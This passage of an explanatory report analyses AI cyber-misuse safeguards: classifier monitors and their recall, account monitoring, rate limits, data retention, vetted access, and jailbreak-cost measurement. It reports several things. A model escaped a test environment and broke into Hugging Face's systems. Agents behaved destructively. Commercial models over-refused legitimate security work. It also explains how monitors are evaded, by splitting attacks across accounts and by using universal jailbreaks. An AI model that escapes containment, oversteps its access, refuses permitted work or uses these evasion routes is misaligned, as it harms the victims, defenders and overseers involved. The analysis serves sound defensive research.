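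Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours testing the final system without finding a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in enough detail. They found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. That result is weak evidence of improvement by itself, but all three newer designs had less than half the older one's rate, so a real improvement is likely.

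The bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is also better evidence of what its participants can do than of what the best attackers can do. Its participants found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version without the probe either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### What carries over to hacking

The rules and test questions in this research all concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The design carries over to cyber misuse fairly easily, because a probe can learn to detect any kind of content for which the developer has labelled examples. OpenAI uses classifiers on internal activity for both biology and hacking.

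The published error rates probably do not carry over to cybersecurity. Few people have an ordinary reason to ask about nerve agents, so a classifier can block the topic broadly and affect few people. But programmers read crash reports and test login pages every day, and attackers do much the same things. Even in its own field, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so its mistakes affected people with specialist questions more.

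The harm also takes a different form. The red-teamers in Anthropic's study were trying to get eight detailed written answers, whereas a cyberattack may consist of hundreds of actions with tools, most of which look routine on their own. Reading each step in context should help, as it did with divided content, but the study doesn't show how well this works over a run of several hours.

When Anthropic added a new cyber classifier to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that harmless requests would trigger the classifier more often during routine coding and debugging.

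### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 also has a fast stage and a slow one, but its fast stage checks for something different.

1. A fast topical classifier checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity or dangerous biology and chemistry. It doesn't judge whether the request is harmful. If the subject is anything else, the monitor does nothing more.
2. If the subject is one of these, a slower model called the safety reasoner examines the conversation. It decides which category of OpenAI's list of threats the answer belongs to, if any.
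3. If the category is high-risk, the system blocks the answer.

On GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, activation classifiers also run while the model writes. If the model's internal activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the product stops displaying text and a separate check examines the content. The answer then either resumes or ends. The patterns of activity differ from model to model, so OpenAI can't simply reuse these classifiers on a new one.

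Sorting conversations by topic has an advantage over Anthropic's first stage, which looks for jailbreaks. A hacking request made to sound legitimate is still about hacking, so the conversation should reach the safety reasoner unless the attacker hides the subject itself. The drawback is that every security professional's conversation goes to the safety reasoner too.

The safety reasoner is a language model trained to apply a written policy. Unlike a fast filter, it can take context into account, but it would be too slow and expensive to run on every conversation. It reviews only the conversations that the first tier flags, so if that tier misses 10% of harmful conversations, the monitor can't catch more than 90%, however good the reasoner is. The reasoner also can't verify whether a user is authorised. For users without trusted access, the policy therefore restricts some work, such as large-scale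 automated searches for flaws and the development of chained exploits, regardless of its purpose.

OpenAI measured the complete monitor's recall, the share of harmful cases it flags, at 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, so it missed about one harmful cyber case in five. The test set was deliberately hard, with borderline cases from real use, conversations that OpenAI's investigators particularly wanted the monitor to catch, and artificial examples of behaviour that OpenAI hadn't yet seen. The monitor would probably catch a larger share of everyday misuse. It might catch much less from someone who studies it and adapts, and AISI's testers did find universal jailbreaks of the whole system in every round.

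OpenAI also reports separate cybersecurity recall figures for prompts (74.9%) and answers (79.8%). If the overall figure counts a case as caught when the monitor flags either one, checking both raised recall by less than a point over checking answers alone. If errors on prompts and answers were independent, checking both would have raised recall to about 95%. The monitor apparently tends to miss the prompt and the answer in the same cases, perhaps because a request that looks like legitimate security work leads to an answer that does too. In biology, checking both added about five points.

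Repeated checks have the same limitation, since a universal jailbreak that gets one message past the monitor has a good chance with the next.

### Why most flags are wrong

The number of harmless users a detector stops depends on its false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags) and on how rare harmful cases are. Recall does not measure either of these. OpenAI published no false-positive rate alongside its recall figures, so the following example uses an invented one.

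Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and that a classifier has 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand, but just 80 of its roughly 1,080 flags, or 7%, are correct. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by so much that even this low error rate produces more flags than the attacks do.

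Making the classifier more sensitive can quickly make this worse. If recall rose to 95% and the false-positive rate to 1%, the classifier would catch 15 more attacks and wrongly flag about 9,000 more harmless conversations. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm an attack could do and on what happens after a flag, because a second check barely affects the user, while a blocked answer can delay a defender by hours.

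Two stages make a low false-positive rate easier to reach. Suppose the first stage catches 95 of the 100 harmful conversations and also flags 5% of the harmless ones, about 50,000. The second stage needs to catch only 84% of the harmful conversations passed to it and can wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones. Together, the stages produce the same 80 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones, although each stage's own false-positive rate is well above 0.1%.

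The average error rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of the million conversations, and all of those errors fall among the 1% that concern security, it blocks about one legitimate security conversation in ten. A developer could truthfully report the 0.1% rate while a security team found the product too unreliable for daily work.

### The complaint from defenders

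*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, makes this complaint for security teams. The title refers to the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work such as analysing malicious software. The main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual commercial model refused to help investigate, and switching to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response.

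Bianco argues that attackers don't face this penalty, because they can choose an open model that doesn't refuse. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a less restricted model in reserve. Luta Security, a security company, calls American developers' guardrails "friendly fire".

The example is strong because Hugging Face needed help during a real break-in, and many victims would lack its expertise to switch models. But the claim that attackers lose nothing goes too far, because open models were still some months behind the leading closed ones in AISI's hacking tests. An attacker who uses an open model to avoid the safeguards therefore gives up some ability, which matters more against well-defended targets and will matter less if open models catch up.

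### How the developers reply

Neither developer denies the problem. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and that this creates friction for harmless users. The company started cautiously and plans to loosen the safeguards as it learns from real use. For now, users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

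Unless misuse itself rose sharply, much of the tenfold increase must have come from blocking activity that the earlier safeguards let through on purpose, or from more cautious settings. The safeguards did not become ten times better at catching attackers. A monitor that already caught more than a tenth of harmful activity couldn't catch ten times as much of it, because recall can't exceed 100%. OpenAI also found that the reasoning monitor performed about as well in its tests as the one for GPT-5.5. Some of the newly blocked activity would have helped attackers, but given the base rates, a good deal of it probably came from defenders and ordinary programmers.

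Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted, and might interrupt long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to security.

Anthropic defends over-blocking because it allows an earlier release. It set a wider safety margin around Fable 5's classifiers than it had for previous models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. In biology, it launched Fable 5 with almost every query blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months.

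According to the same August announcement, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify in detail which harmless uses are exempt, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, Fable 5 then handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, so most of the earlier blocks were evidently unnecessary. The same method could reduce false positives in cyber work, but perhaps not by as much. Most of the improvement in biology was for people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, who are easy to tell apart from weapons researchers. Penetration testers are in the same position as professional biologists with dual-use questions, who still got the weaker model.

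Developers also have to decide whether to tell users about a block. At launch, Fable 5 also limited its help with requests about developing leading AI models, without telling users. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make these safeguards visible. Flagged requests would fall back openly to an older model, as they already did for cyber and biology, according to an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. An attacker can see from an open fallback which attempts failed, which makes the next attempt easier to plan. But a defender who doesn't know that a weaker model checked her code may think the code is safer than it is.

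Better classifiers can prevent only some over-blocking. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reports that the standard GPT-5.6 completed 1.5% of a set of security requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security researchers, completed 95%. The Cyber version is also better at writing exploits, but that is unlikely to explain much of so large a gap. A more accurate classifier might allow some of the blocked requests, but whether others are legitimate depends on who is asking.

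## Safeguards around the account: monitoring, rate limits and vetted access

A developer can learn something about who is asking from the account's history. A penetration tester might work on one client's systems for weeks. An intruder might open an account on Monday, ask about a dozen unrelated companies by Tuesday, and reword every request that the model refuses. Neither pattern proves anything, since testers have several clients and honest people reword requests too. But a classifier that checks one conversation at a time can't detect either one.

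### What shows only across conversations

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends up to 300 will succeed about 95% of the time. Every safeguard that checks the successful message may classify it as harmless. The failed attempts before it, about 100 on average, are much more revealing, but only if the developer has kept a record of them.

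Larger operations can be hard to spot because each step looks ordinary. Anthropic says that state espionage and data extortion show up only when its classifiers examine many requests together. OpenAI assesses GPT-6 Astra's cyber risk across a whole operation or campaign, because a user can spread permissible steps over several sessions, accounts, products and tools and combine the results into an attack.

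A developer can connect the steps only if they share an identifier. OpenAI has run into this problem with a different monitor, which looks for actions by Astra itself that the user didn't ask for. Some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can check each of these and send an alert, but it can't group them into one task or pause the work automatically. Misuse spread over such requests would presumably be hard to piece together too.

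### What happens to a flagged account

OpenAI may act against an account even if every request on it was dual-use. Repeated attempts to chain exploits together, or to search for flaws on a large scale, can count as a pattern of escalation. OpenAI may restrict or ban the account, or invite the user to apply for trusted access. The invitation is a sensible option because defenders who use the model heavily also collect flags. If a penetration tester sends 100 prompts a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, the tester has about 30 flags after a month, possibly more than an intruder who works for one afternoon.

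OpenAI trained a stricter setting into Astra that it can switch on for higher-risk accounts. Under this setting, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber work that the standard policy allows. For these users, the monitors also take in more context and are better at handling evidence from several conversations. A stricter setting is easier to reverse than a ban, so OpenAI can reasonably impose it on weaker evidence. The Astra system card doesn't report how many accounts have the stricter setting or how many of them belong to defenders.

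Enforcement is harder when the account belongs to a business. A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's API may have a million users behind one account, and banning it would cut off all of them because of one person's behaviour. OpenAI therefore lets these companies attach a safety identifier to each end user's requests, so that it can restrict that user alone. The identifier is optional, and the company assigns it. If the company lets people open multiple accounts without checks, an attacker can get a new identifier with each one.

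### The many-turns argument

OpenAI worries less about narrow jailbreaks than universal ones because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and each turn would need a separate narrow jailbreak. Its threat model for GPT-5.6 focuses on an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading exploit in widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar break-in to international banking. Groups that might attempt these attacks, such as mid-tier states and criminal organisations, currently lack some of the skill, staff or money.

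Account monitoring strengthens the argument. A blocked answer costs the attacker one attempt, but a flag can cost them the account and everything they planned to do with it. If each turn carries an independent chance p of exposing the attacker, the chance of remaining uncaught after n turns is:

(1 − p)^n

If a monitor catches 5% of harmful turns and its mistakes are independent, it would catch half of all attackers by the fourteenth turn, and only 0.6% would get through 100 turns. Even a monitor this weak would therefore stop almost every long attack.

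A universal jailbreak undermines that condition, because a disguise that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again. The table uses invented rates to compare the independent case with two others.

| Turns | Independent 5% chance per turn | Half of jailbreaks carry a 10% chance, half carry none | Universal jailbreak with a 0.1% chance per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% uncaught | 67% | 99% |
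| 20 | 36% | 56% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 50% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 50% | 90% |

The middle case has the same average detection rate on the first turn as the independent case, 5%, but half of its attackers are never caught. A developer who knew only the average could be wrong by a factor of more than 80 about how often 100-turn attacks go undetected. Real attackers may do even better, because they can try several jailbreaks and keep the one that attracts the least attention. AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, some of which lasted through long agentic tasks, suggest that the first column is too optimistic about catching skilled attackers.

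The argument is also weaker for the poorly protected systems that indiscriminate attackers target. Breaking into one might take only ten turns, and even with independent detection, 60% of these break-ins would go unnoticed. Attackers are more likely to be caught as they move on to more victims, but that doesn't help the early ones.

Account-level detection can still work against a universal jailbreak if it uses evidence that the jailbreak doesn't disguise. Rewording a request doesn't change how many organisations the account has asked about, how fast the requests arrive, or how many refusals came before the first success. If these signals gave the developer an independent 2% chance of noticing an attacker on each turn, about 13% of attackers would get through 100 turns, assuming the classifiers caught none of them. The share would probably be higher in practice, because an account that looks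 ordinary on one turn will tend to look ordinary on the next.

A universal jailbreak uses the same method to get many different requests past a model's safeguards, and this repetition can also expose it. Once a developer learns about the method, perhaps from a bounty report, it can search its records for other accounts that used the same method. A collection of narrow jailbreaks would leave no common pattern to search for.

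### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make, or how many tokens it can use, in a given time. Developers set these limits partly to share out computing power, but the limits also slow attackers down.

Rate limits can greatly slow the search for a jailbreak. Anthropic's red-teamers needed 198,000 queries to find one high-risk jailbreak of the classifier system it described in January 2026. At a hypothetical limit of 1,000 queries a day, that search would take more than six months on one account but about ten days on 20 accounts. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the developer can stop people from opening more accounts or recognise that the accounts belong together.

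Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, a rate limit does little to protect a single target. A 100-turn attack fits within a limit of 1,000 requests a day. The same attack on 10,000 targets needs a million requests, which would take nearly three years on one account. Rate limits are therefore most useful against indiscriminate attacks, where the many-turns argument is weak.

A developer can't set the limits very low, because agents doing legitimate work also use a lot of computing power. In AISI's tests up to mid-2026, no model completed the simulated corporate attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A cap of one million tokens a day would make that attack take at least 30 days, but it would also make the product nearly useless for large programming jobs. A lower limit for cyber requests alone would spare most programmers, but it would work only if the classifiers recognised those requests.

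Developers publish very little about rate limits as a safeguard. OpenAI's descriptions of the safeguards for GPT-5.6 and Astra cover refusals, monitors, account enforcement and trusted access, but not rate limits. Secrecy is reasonable because an attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it, but it prevents outsiders from judging how much protection the limits add. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the GPT-5.6 red-teamers worked under an ordinary customer's limits. If they had higher limits and no fear of suspension, an outsider might need much longer than they did to find the same jailbreak.

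### Thirty days of records

A developer can link requests to one another only while it still has them. Some business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. On 9 June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that the new rule overrode existing agreements. The rule didn't affect consumers, whose data Anthropic already kept.

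By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Anthropic said that retaining records also lets it study and fix jailbreaks. Its June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so the company aimed to make universal jailbreaks very difficult to find and to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly. Anthropic acknowledged that the retention policy caused real problems with customers.

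*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because the requirement conflicted with their privacy obligations, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. OpenAI had kept zero data retention available to approved customers. But its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety checks for those customers assess each interaction separately, which is the weakness Anthropic had wanted to avoid.

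Both companies then tried to use the records without holding them. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine related interactions in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer can see the full details. Anthropic announced a similar design in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic, the data can stay in the customer's cloud account, and alerts go directly to the customer's staff.

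Sending alerts to the customer makes sense if a criminal has stolen an employee's password, because the company can check with the employee. It works badly if the customer is misusing the model, which seems unlikely for a large bank but more plausible for an obscure firm. Storing each customer's records separately may also make it harder to notice one intruder using credentials from two companies, unless the developer can compare the alerts.

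Until its new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default retention period in November, and the company can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse. Real-time classifiers continue to check the exempt traffic. But Anthropic had said that stolen business credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, so the temporary exemption creates a gap in detecting credentials stolen from these customers.

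OpenAI can close a similar gap for individual customers. In its API documentation, it reserves the right to end zero retention for a customer on particular models if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It must give written notice first, which protects honest customers but would also warn anyone misusing the models.

The 30-day window limits what monitoring can find. If someone spreads 100 suspicious requests evenly over 100 days, only about 30 are on record at any time, unless a flag has preserved the earlier ones. That pace would be too slow to be convenient for attacking a network, so 30 days is probably long enough to monitor most cyber operations.

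### Vetted access

With vetted access, a provider collects evidence of who a user is in advance, rather than inferring it from behaviour as in monitoring. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme accepts individuals and organisations. It is partly intended to help defenders who, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), had been running into high refusal rates on leading models.

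In August 2026 OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, provides general models with fewer restrictions on defensive work. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained further to find unknown flaws, build exploit chains and refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and the Astra system card report how often the models completed different kinds of work.

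| Type of work | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | not reported |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | not reported |
| Advanced requests, such as exploit chains | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

For Sol, Blue removes the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests, but the model can still refuse. Completion of proof-of-concept exploits rose by 85 points without these safeguards, so they evidently caused most of the failures. Completion of the advanced requests rose by only half a point, because Sol itself refused nearly all of them.

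GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol each did better on one of two exploit-writing tests, and OpenAI rated both High. Their maximum capabilities are therefore roughly similar, but their deployment risks are very different. Testing the standard product's safeguards reveals little about what someone could do with a stolen Red account.

Such an account would be valuable to a thief. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system that could give a user unauthorised privileges, and three critical flaws in a widely used database. They are reporting these flaws so that the maintainers can fix them, but a thief would have no reason to report them.

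Vetted access depends on identity checks and on the security of the accounts that pass them. OpenAI requires legal attestations and restricts what approved users may do. From September 2026 it also required individual members to use hardware security keys, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. It continues to monitor approved users, which becomes more important as the programme grows. If each account independently had a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 40% with 50 accounts. With 1,000 accounts, a compromise would be almost certain.

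A developer can also provide vetted access through another company. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme that lets approved security vendors build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into products for their own customers. This brings the model to many defenders who would never apply for access themselves. Because these defenders are the vendors' customers, OpenAI presumably depends on the vendors to know who they are and to limit what the products will do for them.

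Anthropic has given a smaller group access to its least restricted models. At launch, Mythos 5 went to the US government, approved biology researchers and partners in Project Glasswing, under which companies test Anthropic's strongest models on their own systems. In November 2026, Mythos 5 and its two successors were still available only to approved partners. A smaller group is easier to vet and monitor, but it leaves out many of the small organisations that attackers find easiest to break into. OpenAI's wider programme reaches more of these organisations but has more accounts to protect.

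Neither developer's published jailbreak testing shows how well the vetting works. OpenAI's red-teaming reports for GPT-5.6 and Astra cover attacks on the models and their monitors. They don't describe anyone applying with a false identity or trying to take over an approved account, although OpenAI plans for that threat.

### Documented misuse

The best-known case predates these programmes. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage against about 30 organisations. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions, and that at its busiest the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second.

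Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over about ten days, it worked out the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. The attackers succeeded against a small number of their targets.

This case shows that account monitoring can stop an operation that has already got past the safeguards inside the conversation. It also shows how badly the simple many-turns arithmetic, which treats each request as an independent chance of detection, can fail. With a 5% chance of detection per request, the group would almost certainly have been caught within the first hundred requests. For the group to have an even chance of reaching 1,000, the detection rate would have to be only about 0.07% per request. Either the monitoring of individual requests was very weak, or its mistakes were strongly correlated. Anthropic has since added new classifiers and the retention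 rule, so the same method might not last as long today.

A campaign with fewer resources had reached a comparable scale. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. As before, Anthropic banned the accounts only after the intrusions.

The public evidence from 2026 is less specific. In September, Anthropic reported "substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models" over the previous few months, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of the attacks involved agents that behaved destructively on their own, and some of the misuse relied on stolen business credentials. Anthropic didn't say how many cases or victims there were, or how long detection had taken. The statement is a good reason to take stolen accounts seriously, but it doesn't show whether monitoring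 had improved since the espionage campaign.

Reports like these also leave out the campaigns that developers missed. A developer that detected nine in ten campaigns and one that detected one in ten could publish equally impressive reports. It would be more informative to look at break-ins that the victims had investigated and count how many of the ones involving a model had already been flagged by its developer.

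### Several accounts, several providers, and time

An attacker can avoid reaching a review threshold by spreading an attack over several accounts. Suppose each turn has an independent 5% chance of producing a flag, and five flags on one account lead to a review. An attacker who makes 100 turns on one account has about a 56% chance of reaching the threshold. With ten turns on each of ten accounts, the chance that any of them reaches it is only about one in 1,600. If the developer can link the accounts, for instance through payment details or a shared target, it can add up the flags and the chance returns to 56%.

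Linking is much harder across providers. An attacker can use one company's model to examine a network, another's to write code, and an open-weight model on their own computer for whatever the first two refuse. Each developer sees only part of the operation, and nobody monitors the open-weight model. Sharing alerts between companies would help, but it would have to be quick, and customers who object to one developer keeping their records would also object to several comparing them.

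Slow review is a more serious problem in cybersecurity than in biology. Someone planning a biological attack would still have months of laboratory work ahead after getting an answer, so a flag the following week could be early enough. A hacking agent may already be inside the victim's network. If it completes a turn every 30 seconds and a human reviewer needs a day to confirm a flag, it can take another 2,880 turns before the review is done. Automatic suspension would remove most of that delay, but a false alarm could then cut off a defender who is responding to a real break-in.

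## Effort and cost as measures of how well safeguards hold

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by December 2025, and it found more in each round of its work on GPT-5.6 in 2026. If testers reported only whether they got past the safeguards, almost every product would get the same result, including products that anyone can jailbreak in minutes. Many testers therefore report how many hours of expert time or how much money the jailbreak took.

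### From ten minutes to seven hours

The first public figures on attack times come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which UK AISI published in December 2025. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

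The two times measure different kinds of work. On the earlier system, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes leave out the time somebody else had spent inventing it. On the later system, the expert had to invent a new attack. Requiring this is an improvement because it stops attackers who can only copy. But the improvement could disappear quickly if someone publishes the seven-hour attack and the developer doesn't fix the weakness. The next attacker may then need only 10 minutes again.

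Two systems are also too few to establish a trend. Another fortyfold increase would have brought the time to about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, but AISI needed only six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. This suggests that the earlier increase can't be assumed to continue. It doesn't prove that progress stopped, because the test concerned hacking, which is harder to police than biology. Davies, whose team makes these measurements, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

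### Differences between developers and kinds of misuse

Attack times vary just as much among models of the same age. The thirtyfold gap Davies found between biology and other kinds of harm was on a single model. He also compared the latest models from different developers and found that some took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

UK AISI points to differences in investment and to developers' choices about which products and subjects to protect. A developer that publishes only how long it took to jailbreak its product for biological misuse may therefore make the product look much safer than it is, if an attacker could misuse it in other subjects within minutes.

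### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Unlike AISI's report, FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 names the systems it compares, and it expresses their resistance in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the figures were derived.

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidate attacks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The candidates had to get answers to 360 harmful requests, which they call attacker goals, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half stated a harmful purpose openly.

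Trying every candidate on every request would have taken more than two million tests for four models, so the researchers screened the candidates first. They tested each one on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tested it on all 72. A jailbreak counted as universal in a domain if it worked on at least 75% of the full set. Automated graders checked whether each answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful detail.

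| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed candidates | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 |
| Cyber only, for an attacker who screens candidates first | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
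| Cyber only, for an attacker who fully tests every candidate | $954 | $6,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each come to about $3,700. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and slight variations on one trick are not independent chances of success. The last two rows therefore estimate what an attacker would spend trying candidates one at a time until one works, with a correction for near-duplicates.

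The cost estimates depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the average for Grok 4.5 in cyber at $24, so the estimates for one model in one domain run from $24 to $954, a range about as wide as AISI's fortyfold improvement. FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold also depends on the method. In cyber, Fable 5's minimum is only 2.3 times the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the attacker fully tests every candidate. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than the cost estimates.

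The graders probably missed some jailbreaks. When FAR.AI's red-teamers checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless or useless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. In cyber, the graders missed 11%, so a jailbreak that worked on 80% of requests would have scored about 71% and not counted as universal.

In biology, the graders missed a third of successful jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67% and fail the test. The spread can't have been quite that even, because the researchers found ten universal biology jailbreaks on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, the misses are a reason for caution about one of the leaderboard's more encouraging results, that neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology. The graders' errors are less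 of a concern for the strongest products, because a hand check of 200 attempts against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, older models from the same two developers, found no real jailbreaks.

The test has a more basic limitation for hacking, because the models answered in text, without tools, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. A jailbreak that scores well on it might still fail partway through a real hacking attempt.

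### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet it. The standard requires only defences that other developers already use and have described publicly, so a developer that fails can't easily argue that meeting it is impossible. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the models they buy to meet the standard.

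Passing the standard is much weaker evidence than failing it, because the standard leaves out attacks that change in response to the product's answers, and a developer could train specifically against the attacks it includes. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested resulted from more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so other developers may take a while to catch up.

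### What a failed search shows

The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound. If one in 333 random candidates were a universal jailbreak, a search of 1,000 would find none only about 5% of the time. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that working candidates are rarer than that, and $14,000 is what the average search would cost at that rate.

This bound depends on how long FAR.AI searched. Ten thousand failures would have raised it about tenfold without any change to the products. It is also the same for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and biology on the two weaker models, although their true resistance may differ a lot. Because the bound is on an average, some attackers would succeed after spending less. At the limiting rate, someone who spent $1,400 would have about a one in ten chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

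More importantly, the bound applies only to this search method. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found them for both. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's time costs $1,200, less than a tenth of the supposed minimum. The two results are compatible because AISI's testers could adapt their attacks while FAR.AI fixed its candidates in advance, and because OpenAI changed its safeguards after AISI's tests.

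### Whose hours, and what counts as an attempt

AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than the seven hours its expert needed. Estimates for experts also differ, even for the best-defended products. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. With grey-box access, AISI's testers often needed only hours for GPT-5.6. Differences in access and in what the attack had to achieve could explain much of the gap. The same product might therefore take hours in one test and weeks in another, so a reported time is hard to interpret unless the tester also says who did the work and what they could see.

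Experience also saves money by reducing the number of attempts an attacker needs. Of the 500 candidates that FAR.AI's red-teamer designed, 77% were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. An attacker with the red-teamer's judgement would need one or two attempts, while a random search would need about 16 on average. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers are about two and 56. FAR.AI's headline price includes only API fees, not the red-teamer's years of practice or the work of building the toolkit.

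Automation replaces human effort with computing power. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert who needs seven hours per attack can manage about one a day, while software can run on a hundred machines at once. If testers count only human hours, a product can appear to get weaker when its attackers have just bought more computing power.

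Gray Swan's public tracker avoids this problem by reporting the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards, which doesn't depend on wages or API prices. In November 2026 that chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once about 95% of the time against Neon and about half the time against Astra. However, one success isn't necessarily a universal jailbreak.

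### One search, many uses

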